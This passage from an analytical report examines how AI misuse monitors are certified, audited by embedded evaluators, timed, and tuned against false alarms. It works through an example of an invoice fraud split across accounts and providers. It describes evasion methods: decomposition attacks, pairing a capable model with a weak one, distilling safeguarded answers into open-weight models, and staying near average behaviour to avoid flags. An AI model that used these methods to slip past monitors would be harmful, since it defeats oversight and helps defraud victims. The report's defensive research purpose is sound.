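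### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues would apply a similar rule to an outside auditor's published conclusions. Under what they call live certification, each certificate lists its assumptions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. It also states how large a change would require another evaluation. When an assumption stops holding, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. Companies would warn auditors of changes in advance, and an oversight body could publish the current status of each company's audits.

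There are precedents for continuing assurance. Organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls between audits, and an aviation company that no longer meets the terms of its approval must apply for an amendment. But AI companies may change their products much more often, and some changes in behaviour are subtle or gradual. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what counts as a material change. Srivastava's table includes a rule, but someone still has to decide whether a model update is minor or major, and the company has an interest in that decision.

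A certificate that lapses too easily could also discourage repairs. Srivastava regards every improvement as a new claim that needs its own evidence. So an engineer who makes a monitor more sensitive after an attack changes something the old test result depended on, and a company worried about its certificate might delay the repair. A better rule would let the company make the repair at once and mark the claim as awaiting a retest, without treating that as a breach.

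### One claim, from first test to failure

The claim "the monitor catches at least 80% of distributed attacks at a 1% false positive rate" describes better performance than Brown and colleagues' monitor achieved. It is also too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which attacks it covers or when a flag counts. A testable version might cover four named kinds of attack, with each attack spread over at most ten accounts and 60 days. The monitor would have to flag at least 80% of these attacks before the attacker received the last piece, while flagging at most 1% of harmless sessions.

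In the earlier example of 200 staged attacks, the monitor flagged 160, or 80%. That result fails by Srivastava's standard, because the true recall could be as low as about 75%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the monitor has to flag at least 170 of the 200.

To meet the 1% limit as well, the monitor can wrongly flag no more than 83 of 10,000 harmless sessions sampled from real traffic. Reviewers need to read only the flagged sessions, since no others can be false positives. They will still make some mistakes, because a session that looks innocent may be one piece of a fraud.

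Suppose the monitor flags 174 of the 200 staged campaigns and 78 of the 10,000 harmless sessions, so that both results pass. The provider enters them in the register with the date, the versions of the agent and the monitor, the alert threshold, the maximum task length, the kinds of attack and the 90 days for which it keeps logs. For the most serious risks, Srivastava's default is to limit permission to operate to 90 days, and the provider adopts that as the claim's expiry date. Any of these events would end or narrow the claim sooner:

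| Event | Why the old result may not hold | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The provider gives the agent a new model | A more capable agent can do more with each request, so an attacker may need fewer pieces and leave fewer traces | Lapses until someone repeats the staged attacks |
| The provider allows tasks to run for days instead of hours | The monitor has to find the same evidence in a much longer record | Lapses for the longer tasks |
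| Investigators discover a new attack pattern | The test contained no attacks of that kind | Excludes the new pattern until testers have staged it |
| The provider keeps logs for 30 days instead of 90 | An attacker can wait five weeks between pieces, and the provider will have deleted the earlier ones | Lapses for campaigns longer than 30 days |

The change in log retention would be easy to miss. A privacy lawyer might order it for good reasons, without changing the monitor or knowing that the claim depends on old logs. If the register lists retention as a critical dependency, the person responsible for the claim has a reason to ask whether it has changed. A new attack pattern is harder to notice because nothing inside the company has changed. The provider has to learn of it from an incident, from other companies or researchers, or from testers who invent it before attackers do.

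The monitoring team can do the daily checks, but other people should also test its work. Srivastava grades safeguards as present, designed, observed or verified, and a safeguard counts as verified only when an independent party has checked the evidence that it works. For the most serious risks, the default is a monthly retest and independent verification every 90 days. A separate team inside the company could therefore stage 30 new campaigns a month, and outside evaluators could repeat the full test every 90 days. Neither group should announce its test dates, because reviewers who expect a test may read alerts more carefully that week.

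A monthly test of 30 campaigns will reliably detect only large declines in recall. Suppose the team records a failure whenever the monitor misses ten or more campaigns. If recall is still 87%, as in the first test, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.4% a month. If recall has fallen to 60%, the test has an 82% chance of detecting the decline. If recall has fallen to 75%, which is already below the promised level, the chance is only about 20%. A monitor with 75% recall would almost certainly fail the full test of 200 campaigns, so the provider needs both tests.

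The response to a failed retest should depend on the harm. For high-consequence harms, which Srivastava defines as severe or irreversible, the default is to refer the decision to a higher authority, and to stop the system if the failed safeguard was the only barrier. Offering the agent to fewer customers would not be enough, because it reduces the number of attacks without blocking any of them. Help with a biological weapon would clearly count as high-consequence, but the invoice fraud probably would not, since the sum is modest and a bank can sometimes recover the payment.

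In the fraud case, the provider could withdraw the claim, tell the auditor and any customers who relied on it, and restrict what new accounts can do until a repaired monitor passes the full test. It should also run the repaired monitor over all traffic since the last successful test, because a monitor that fails in June may have been missing frauds since it passed in April. The provider can do this only if it has kept the logs.

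### Evaluators who work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues, mainly at the AI governance research centre GovAI, point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that many events that should trigger a review are visible only from inside the company. If a company shortens its log retention, for example, an outside evaluator who visits every 90 days has to rely on the company to report it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices and have access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's.

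In the first pilot, at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the incident in which its models broke out of a test environment. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. The pilots showed that outsiders with internal access can find weaknesses in monitoring that a company has missed and can help explain an incident.

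Charnock and colleagues focus on agents that AI companies use internally and that may cause harm without a malicious user. They want evaluators to check whether a monitor covers the activity that matters, whether it flags harmful behaviour reliably, and whether someone reviews the flags and acts on them. The same checks would be useful for a monitor that looks for fraud by customers, though this extends their proposal. An embedded evaluator could follow a staged fraud from the first request until someone closes the account. Testing only the finished model would reveal none of this, which is one reason Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for inside access. But following a fraud through the company would involve customers' private conversations, so the company would need privacy protections that its own agents' logs mostly don't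 require.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments be continuous, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or material change. A review with a fixed end leaves a gap before the next one, and a deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing something unexpected. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, including their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. In the worked example, the evaluators could report each quarter whether the 80% claim had been renewed,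 narrowed or withdrawn.

### What companies had done by December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

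Anthropic has begun to carry out its commitment. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

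OpenAI has started on a narrower basis. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Both assessments have fixed terms, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous work.

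Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. For example, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also says the pilot appears much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

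Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI describing the first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they would not cover a customer who splits up an invoice fraud. Embedded assessment exists in practice, but OpenAI's pilots will not provide the evidence needed for a claim like the one in the worked example.

### Objections to continuous assurance

Continuous assessment is expensive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company must provide vetting, equipment, workspace and staff time, and that the burden on evaluators is probably heavier because few organisations can do the work. They reply that much of the company's effort resembles the routine work of bringing in new employees, that standard contracts would reduce it further, and that a permanent team doesn't have to relearn the company's systems before every review. This is a good answer for a large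 AI company, but it is less convincing about evaluators, at least for the next few years. If the six companies that met White House officials in December each hosted six evaluators, they would need 36, and some of those people would have to stop testing models before release.

Companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices will overhear trade secrets. Leaks are a serious concern for misuse monitoring, because a fraudster who learned the alert threshold and the log-retention period could plan around both. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, supervised access and checks on any material that leaves the building. They argue that these measures can make on-site work safer than remote access, which attackers can exploit with stolen passwords. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. If it is strict enough, an evaluator could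 be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can move there directly.

Another risk is capture, in which evaluators become too sympathetic to the company they examine. Other industries accept this risk to have inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, keeps a continuous presence at the largest banks. Regulators limit capture with rules on rotation and later employment. For example, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues propose similar rules for AI, and suggest that the embedded team's colleagues outside the company should review the team's findings.

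These precedents show that permanent inspection is workable, but they are weaker evidence that AI evaluators will be independent. Nuclear and bank inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be on site. METR and Apollo Research are at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to have them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report, even when payment doesn't depend on the result. They call for urgent research into payment arrangements that don't make auditors depend on the companies they examine. Rotating the staff wouldn't solve this, because the evaluators' organisation would still want to be invited back.

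Finally, continuous assurance may produce regular paperwork but very little insight. A team could keep every date in the register current while repeating the same 200 attacks, which the monitor's developers will eventually learn to catch. Srivastava's scheme offers some protection, because the company can't record that it has learned from a failure or near miss unless it has changed the evaluation, for instance by adding a new attack. The scheme also reserves some monitoring effort for random audits.

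None of this will help if the company ignores the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could guard against this by publishing how many new attacks its testers tried each quarter, how many got past the monitor, and what it changed as a result.

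## Can a monitor act in time without stopping honest users?

Of the four approaches, only a monitor that runs alongside the agent can stop a fraudulent email before the agent sends it. An auditor may arrive months after an invoice fraud, and Anthropic's staff needed ten days to map the espionage campaign of 2025. But a monitor that runs alongside the agent has to act on incomplete evidence, and nearly everyone it watches is honest. If the provider makes it wait for stronger evidence, the harm may happen first, but letting it act on weaker evidence will stop more honest users.

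### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define "in time" by marking two points in the record of each harmful session. The first, *t*₁, is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful. The second, *t*₂, is the tool call that carries out the user's overall goal. The harm window is the stretch between them, *W* = [*t*₁, *t*₂]. A monitor's first flag is premature if it comes before *t*₁ and too late if it comes after *t*₂.

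The transcript of the password theft described earlier has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. At message 1, the user has only asked for public information about the company, and by message 71 the attacker already has the passwords.

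The interval metric gives a monitor one point for a harmful session if its first flag, at message *f*, falls inside *W*, and nothing otherwise. The goal is to choose the monitor and its alert threshold so as to

maximise P(*f* ∈ *W* | harmful session), subject to P(any flag | harmless session) ≤ *α*.

The limit *α*, the false positive budget, is the same 10% cap as in their other results.

The definition fits some kinds of misuse better than others. Pramod and colleagues' labelling rules count drafting a forged document as preparation, so in the invoice fraud the window would probably not open until the agent starts sending emails. If the fraudster copies the letter and sends it personally, the window never opens. The language model that labelled the transcripts found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful decomposition transcripts, and the researchers left those out of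 the interval score. The window can also close too soon. A company may take a week to pay a false invoice, so a flag raised the day after the letter went out could still save the money if the provider warns somebody.

### Where the first flags fell

Of the benchmark's roughly 6,200 synthetic transcripts, about 1,750 cover decomposition attacks and their harmless counterparts, 1,644 show the agent refusing, and 2,828 cover prompt injection. A single Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's messages and invented the tool results. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts, 14 using language models with different prompts and three using guard models.

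In the earlier comparison, monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless decomposition transcripts well, and the one that read the whole session had an AUC of 0.95. But these monitors placed their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts.

Even those figures are flattering, because they use the threshold that turned out best on the test data. Pramod and colleagues also set each threshold in advance, on a separate sample of harmless transcripts. The first flags of the Gemma monitors then fell as follows:

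| What the monitor reads and scores | Too early | In the window | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations from the session, for suspicion | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Agent's latest message, for the action | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Whole session, for the agent's latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Whole session, for the aim of the tasks | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |

Hardly any flags came too late, so on this evidence monitors are fast enough. The problem is that they usually flag a task before the agent has done anything labeled harmful.

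How much that matters depends on what set off the early flags. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's login details. In two cases the label was probably a few steps late, and one flag had no harmful content behind it. A provider would want to know about most of these sessions. The metric also penalizes flags that come just one message early. The monitor that scored the aim of the tasks often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent's harmful reply. When the team counted only flags on the agent's messages, that monitor's best in-window share rose from 17% to 41%. The labels are not precise enough to support such a fine distinction, since two models picked the same starting message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

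So the interval score probably understates how often a monitor has a good reason to flag a harmful session. It is more useful as a warning that monitors react to preparatory steps, which honest users also take.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that go wrong by themselves and counted how often a monitor's first alert came at an agent's first unauthorised step or within three steps after it. A monitor with 847 hand-written rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but its alerts were timely in only 23% of the runs it flagged, about what random timing would give. More than three-quarters of its alerts fell on harmless code before the agent had done anything wrong, so most of its recall was luck. A user who plans a decomposition attack has the harmful goal from the first message, so an early flag can be a correct inference. Recall alone does not distinguish such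 a flag from a lucky one.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the window when the risk first becomes visible and ends it at the last step where stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. Under that definition, a flag on the deceptive draft at message 14 could count as timely. This definition suits a provider better if its first response is mild, because a visible risk is enough reason to ask the user a question but a poor reason to ban them.

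Refusals add to false alarms, even for monitors that judge actions. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, these monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most models, always because of the preparation before the refusal. Each alert takes a reviewer's time even though the agent has already prevented the harm.

Pramod and colleagues also tested a stricter limit on false alarms, 2% of harmless transcripts instead of 10%. They ran three main monitor designs against two kinds of attack with Gemma, and in five of the six combinations no threshold met the 2% limit. In those five, the monitor gave its maximum score to more than 2% of harmless transcripts, so even the strictest threshold flagged too many. A 2% false-alarm rate would still be far too high for a large provider.

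### Small errors over long tasks

A monitor that judges every step of a long task has many chances to be wrong. If its errors are independent, the formula for repeated test runs applies, with steps in place of runs. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of interrupting an honest user's 500-step task at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. At 5,000 steps, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance at 1% for a 500-step task, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 50,000.

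This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is a weak assumption. The steps of one task share files, vocabulary and a purpose, so a monitor that wrongly flags a security test at step 10 will probably flag it again at step 11. If all the errors fell in the same few tasks, the monitor would interrupt far fewer than 39% of tasks, perhaps as few as 0.1%. It would then interrupt the same people repeatedly, mostly those whose honest work looks suspicious. A provider can't work out from a per-step rate where it falls between these extremes, so it has to measure false alarms per task, at the task lengths its customers use.

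The chance of a false alarm over a whole task can be limited in advance. *E-valuator* (2025) warns that well-calibrated scores don't control false alarms by themselves, and treats monitoring as a statistical test that continues for as long as the agent works. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the central quantity, *M*ₜ, which is how many times likelier the scores up to step *t* are in a bad run than in a good one, like the ratio for the 12-step session earlier. The monitor raises an alarm when *M*ₜ reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, that is 100. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that a good run has at most an *α* chance of setting off the alarm, however long it lasts.

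Both papers predict whether an agent will succeed at its task, but the same test could apply to misuse. In the earlier example, where each step was 1.5 times more likely under a harmful plan, the ratio passes 100 at the twelfth step. The invoice fraud has only five requests, which would give a ratio of 7.6 with clues of that strength. To set off the alarm by the fifth request, the clues would have to average about 2.5 each. The guarantee therefore protects honest users on long tasks, but the monitor misses short attacks with weak clues. The guarantee also assumes that the provider knows how honest sessions score, which can change whenever customers find a new use for the agent.

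### Rare misuse and a second look

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has 85% recall and a false positive rate of 1% per session. On average, the monitor flags 8.5 of the harmful sessions and about 10,000 honest ones, so about one flag in 1,200 is correct. Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor had a higher false positive rate, 1.47%.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of agent failures, but 87% of the runs in that test were failures. It advises companies to set the alert threshold by how many alerts their staff can handle. If the million sessions arrive daily and 20 reviewers can each read 40 alerts a day, they can review at most 0.08% of the sessions.

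A second stage of review makes this more manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor reads only the flagged sessions, confirming 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the honest ones. The figures are invented. The last row shows what happens if the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

| Sessions remaining | Harmful | Honest | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
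| All traffic | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first monitor | 8.5 | about 10,000 | 0.085% |
| After the second, with independent errors | 7.65 | 100 | 7.1% |
| After the second, with shared errors | 7.65 | 1,080 | 0.7% |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, about one case in 14 is now real. At ten minutes a case, the human reviewers' work falls from about 1,700 hours to 18. Recall drops from 85% to 76.5% because the second monitor can only remove flags.

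For the last row, suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 honest sessions come from people whose work closely resembles an attack. Because of this resemblance, the second monitor confirms half of them, plus 1% of the other 8,000. That leaves 1,080 honest sessions, which take about 180 hours of human review. The review workload depends on the second monitor's false positive rate on honest sessions that the first monitor has already flagged. Here that rate is nearly 11%, even though it may have been 1% when the monitor's makers tested it on ordinary traffic.

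In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from existing agent monitors. Depending on the monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe runs, even though unsafe runs are far more common in such datasets than in real use. True and false alarms received similar scores, so a second check that only raised the threshold on the same score would work poorly, because it would remove both. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to rank the alarms so that reviewers see the most likely false ones first. If reviewers had time for only 5% of the alarms, they would find a third more false ones with this ranking than with the strongest competing method. Yan and colleagues also note that when several such models agree, they may share a bias.

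A good second stage needs evidence the first stage doesn't use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, one version of the cascade passed about 10% of traffic to its second classifier. The final version combines a probe on the model's activations with a classifier that reads the text, and Anthropic reports that each detects things the other misses. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

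This is the best evidence that a monitor can intervene immediately and rarely interrupt honest users, but it comes from screening single exchanges for help with weapons of mass destruction, where the forbidden content is fairly distinctive. If each of an agent's 500 steps counted as a query and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.05% per query would interrupt 22% of honest tasks. Errors probably cluster, so the true share would be lower, but we can't calculate how much lower from a per-query rate.

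### When honest and harmful work look the same

A company can hire a security tester to scan its network, try stolen passwords and send its staff deceptive emails, as a real attacker would. The tester and the attacker may give an agent the same instructions in the same order. If they do, the likelihood ratio for every step is 1, and reading more steps doesn't help a monitor tell them apart. If 99 of every 100 people who make a certain series of requests are testers, even the best possible monitor would still assign a 1% probability that the user is an attacker after reading the whole series.

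The training data in *StepSafe* illustrates the same point. Gu and colleagues paired each unsafe run with a safe one that has the same goal and opening but differs in a single permission, recipient, action or fact about where something came from. A monitor can learn to notice that difference if it appears in the record, but the record doesn't show that the bank account belongs to the fraudster.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* found a similar overlap in the calls that agents' tools made to the operating system, such as those to open files or contact other computers. The typical harmless session matched the typical malicious one on each of the most informative measurements, and the two groups differed only among the most extreme sessions, roughly the top tenth. Most of the attacks came from tampered tools or planted instructions, not from the user, but the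 result suggests that an attacker who stays near the average is hard to pick out even with very detailed records. An honest tester with a deadline may well have a more extreme session than a patient attacker who chooses to stay near the average.

Alfano and colleagues' probe raised more false alarms for security testers, the professionals who find weaknesses before criminals do, than for other users. An average over all users would hide this difference.

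The missing evidence has to come from outside the conversation, since the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign also said they were testers. A provider could ask a tester to prove control of the target system or supply a contract that the system's owner can confirm. Checking customers in advance would make long security tasks much less frustrating for those who pass. But it would also make their accounts worth stealing, so the provider would still have to watch for sudden changes in what a verified account does.

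### Responses short of closing the account

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the provider responds to it. *RESCUE* (2026) shows this for robots, using alarms about failures rather than misuse. It judged monitors by five common measures of detection and timing, and the verdict was favorable in 61 of 75 cases. But acting on the alarms did not produce better outcomes than ignoring them in any of the 15 combinations tested. The alarms were well timed, but the interventions they triggered didn't help enough to justify the interruptions.

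A provider can make a similar comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged session is harmful, *S* the loss that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response if the user is honest. Responding is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*S* + *C*).

The table applies this to an invoice fraud that would cost the victim $5,000. The other figures are invented.

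| Response | Share of frauds it stops | Cost to an honest user | Worth doing if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user a question | 10% | $1 | 0.2% |
| Pause the task for human review | 80% | $25 | 0.6% |
| Close the account | 95% | $1,000 | 17% |

After the first monitor alone, *p* was 0.085%, too low to justify even asking the user a question. Adding a second monitor whose errors were independent of the first's raised *p* to 7.1%, enough to justify pausing the task but not closing the account. When the two monitors shared errors, *p* was 0.7%, which barely justified a pause. The responses a provider can justify therefore depend on how much independent evidence the second monitor adds.

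The formula can mislead when the possible harm is very large, because it compares closing an account with doing nothing. If closing an account would prevent a loss of $100 million, the formula would justify closing it at a 0.001% probability of harm. That was the share of harmful sessions in all traffic, so the provider would have to ban everybody. The provider should instead compare closing the account with pausing it when a pause would prevent most of the same harm at a fortieth of the cost to honest users.

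**Asking.** Gu and colleagues trained a monitor to choose between letting the agent continue, asking for clarification and stopping it. Training rewarded the monitor most for asking when the risk was visible but the agent had not yet broken a rule, and for stopping when the agent was about to break one. At the last step where the harm was still preventable, only stopping was rewarded. On five benchmarks, the method had a Youden's J (recall minus the false positive rate) of 53.0, against 46.2 for the next-best open guardrail. At that score, a monitor that caught 80% of harmful cases would also flag 27% of harmless ones. Asking is a sensible way to handle so many false alarms when the user is honest and the agent is confused. But a fraudster will lie, and will learn from the question that somebody has noticed. Asking is more useful if the provider can check the answer.

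**Slowing.** In Pramod and colleagues' decomposition transcripts, the median harm window was ten messages, which an agent can get through long before a person has read an alert. If review takes half an hour, a delay of three minutes per message would make a ten-message window last long enough for the review, but it would also add 25 hours to an honest task of 500 steps. It makes more sense to delay only the few steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment or an email to a stranger.

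**Pausing and human review.** Pausing an agent gives a reviewer time to prevent harm, even if the review takes an hour. But it also interrupts honest users, who may leave an agent running overnight and find in the morning that it stopped at midnight. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists separate channels through which people can receive an alert, approve an action or take over from the agent, as well as hooks for rolling back what it has done. Rollback lets a provider wait for more evidence when the agent is editing files, because someone can restore the old versions, but it can't undo an email that the victim has read.

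**Closing the account** stops the current task and anything else the user has planned on that account. It hurts an honest customer more than any other response does, yet it may do little to stop an attacker with spare accounts. It is easier to justify after an investigation has linked several sessions, as in Anthropic's published cases, than after a single automatic flag.

Providers already combine fast and slow responses. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for example, describes classifiers that run during a conversation and separate measures against accounts.

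### What the published figures show

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025).

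The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% in late 2025 to about 11% in early 2026. The totals are consistent with faster enforcement catching more honest people, but also with the company becoming more willing to correct its mistakes.

The number of wrongful bans is also very uncertain. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the rest would have won appeals at the same rate, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules or who run thousands of fake accounts have less reason to appeal. Some appeals will also concern bans from an earlier period.

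These figures don't give a false positive rate for misuse monitors. Many of the 11.4 million may have nothing to do with harmful requests, because Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. The company also doesn't publish how many sessions its monitors flagged, how many tasks they interrupted, or how many users received a warning instead of a ban. The published figures also leave out honest users who give up after a monitor stops their agent at, say, step 300.

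### The field data that would settle it

A provider could answer this question with data from its own service. To measure timing, testers would stage attacks in live traffic and record when the agent first committed to a harmful action, when the monitor flagged it, when the provider responded, and whether the attack had succeeded by then. A flag that sits in a queue for two days counts as late, even if the monitor raised it quickly.

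Reviewers would measure how often monitoring disrupts honest users by taking a random sample of long tasks and counting the honest ones that the provider questioned, delayed, paused or ended. They would need separate figures for different task lengths, for different kinds of work, and for security testers. About 3,000 honest tasks without a wrongful pause would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the provider pauses fewer than one honest task in 1,000. The provider might have to accept a higher rate for security testers and disclose it.

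The provider should also run both stages of its monitoring on the same random sample of sessions, including some that the first stage cleared. That would show how often both stages make the same mistake, a rate that made a tenfold difference in the example of a million sessions. Finally, the provider could randomly assign different mild responses to low-risk flags, such as asking some users a question and briefly delaying others. It could then compare how many honest users abandon their work and how many staged attacks still succeed under each response.

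If a provider stopped 80% of staged attacks before they succeeded while pausing fewer than one in 1,000 honest long tasks, that would be strong evidence that monitors can act in time against attacks of that kind. If stopping 80% required pausing one in 20 honest long tasks, automatic intervention would make sense for the most serious harms, but the provider would do better to investigate ordinary fraud afterwards.

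## Can any one party see enough of the activity?

Even a provider with all of these figures would know only about its own traffic. The operator of the fake dating apps in Anthropic's report used models from several AI companies, and the invoice fraudster could do the same. Each company would then see only part of the fraud, however well its monitor handled timing and false alarms.

### Safe models in combination

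*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024; published at ICML 2025) shows that an attacker can gain a lot from using two models together, even if neither is dangerous alone. The attacker has a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that rarely refuses but makes many mistakes. At each turn the attacker chooses which model to prompt, giving the capable model the parts of the task that are hard but harmless and the weak model the parts that are easy but harmful. Since the capable model never produces anything harmful, better refusal training would not stop the attack.

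In the main test, the attacker had to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 variations of the task. Claude 3 Opus wrote sound code and Llama 2 70B added the flaw. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded about 3% of the time at best, even when it did the work in the same two stages, so the gain came from combining the models. Other pairs gained less. For example, Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the programs and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates are less reliable than the size of the gain.

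Success mostly rose when either model in the pair was stronger. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test a new model in combination with others and keep testing after release, because another company's next model could make an old one more dangerous. GPT-5 showed the same weakness in the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues. It answered almost none of the hard biology questions when asked directly, but when a weak model split them into harmless-looking questions, GPT-5 answered 48% of those.

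An attacker may not need both models at the same time. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, put thousands of harmless questions from a neighbouring field to a safeguarded model, and trained an open-weight model on the answers. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately.) They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

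(*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*).

Here *W* is the open-weight model's score before training, *F* is its score after training, and *S* is the stronger model's score with its safeguards bypassed. On eight tasks about chemical weapons, training closed about 40% of the gap. It closed more when the safeguarded model was stronger or there were more answers to train on. The 40% is a rough figure because the language model that graded the results agreed with human experts on 88% of comparisons but caught only about half of the planted errors.

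In this attack, the safeguarded model's provider receives only harmless questions, all before the attacker attempts anything harmful, so even a complete record of the account would contain no harmful request.

### What each party knows about the fraud

Suppose the invoice fraudster sends requests A and B to one AI company and C and D to another, then runs an open-weight model at home to schedule and send the emails.

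| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| First AI company | A and B, with account and payment details | The letter, the emails and the bank account |
| Second AI company | C and D, with account and payment details | The choice of victim, the emails and the owner of the bank account |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Nothing | Everything |
| Victim | The letter and the false invoice | All the requests |
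| Bank that receives the money | Who opened the account, and where the money goes next | How the fraudster prepared the letter |

In the earlier example, 12 independent clues, each 1.5 times as likely under a harmful plan as under a harmless one, gave a combined ratio of about 130. If each company sees only four of them and the last four stay on the fraudster's computer, each company has a ratio of about 5. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, that raises the probability of harm to only 0.5%. If the two companies pooled their records, the ratio would be about 26 and the probability 2.5%, still far below the 11% that all 12 clues would give.

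Activity on open-weight models is the hardest to recover because no company's monitor runs there. Reflection AI built its cyber probe for Beam, but someone who downloads Beam can run it without the probe. In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reported that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss remained less capable on average than the company's o3, even after training designed to make gpt-oss as harmful as possible. It also warned that even small open models might later reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk.

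How much an AI company can see therefore depends on how much the attacker still needs from it. GLM-5 gained nothing as a planner by delegating disguised tasks, so an attacker with an equally strong private model could avoid leaving records with any provider.

### Limiting what each answer gives away

A provider that can't tell who will combine its answers could limit how much each answer helps with a harmful goal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (ICLR 2025) work out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* what such a defence could guarantee and what its drawbacks would be.

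They begin with a harmful question *q* whose correct answer is *a*\*. Before contacting the provider's model, the attacker gives *a*\* a probability of p(*a*\* | *q*). After collecting a set of replies *h*, the attacker's probability is p(*a*\* | *h*, *q*). The impermissible information leakage is

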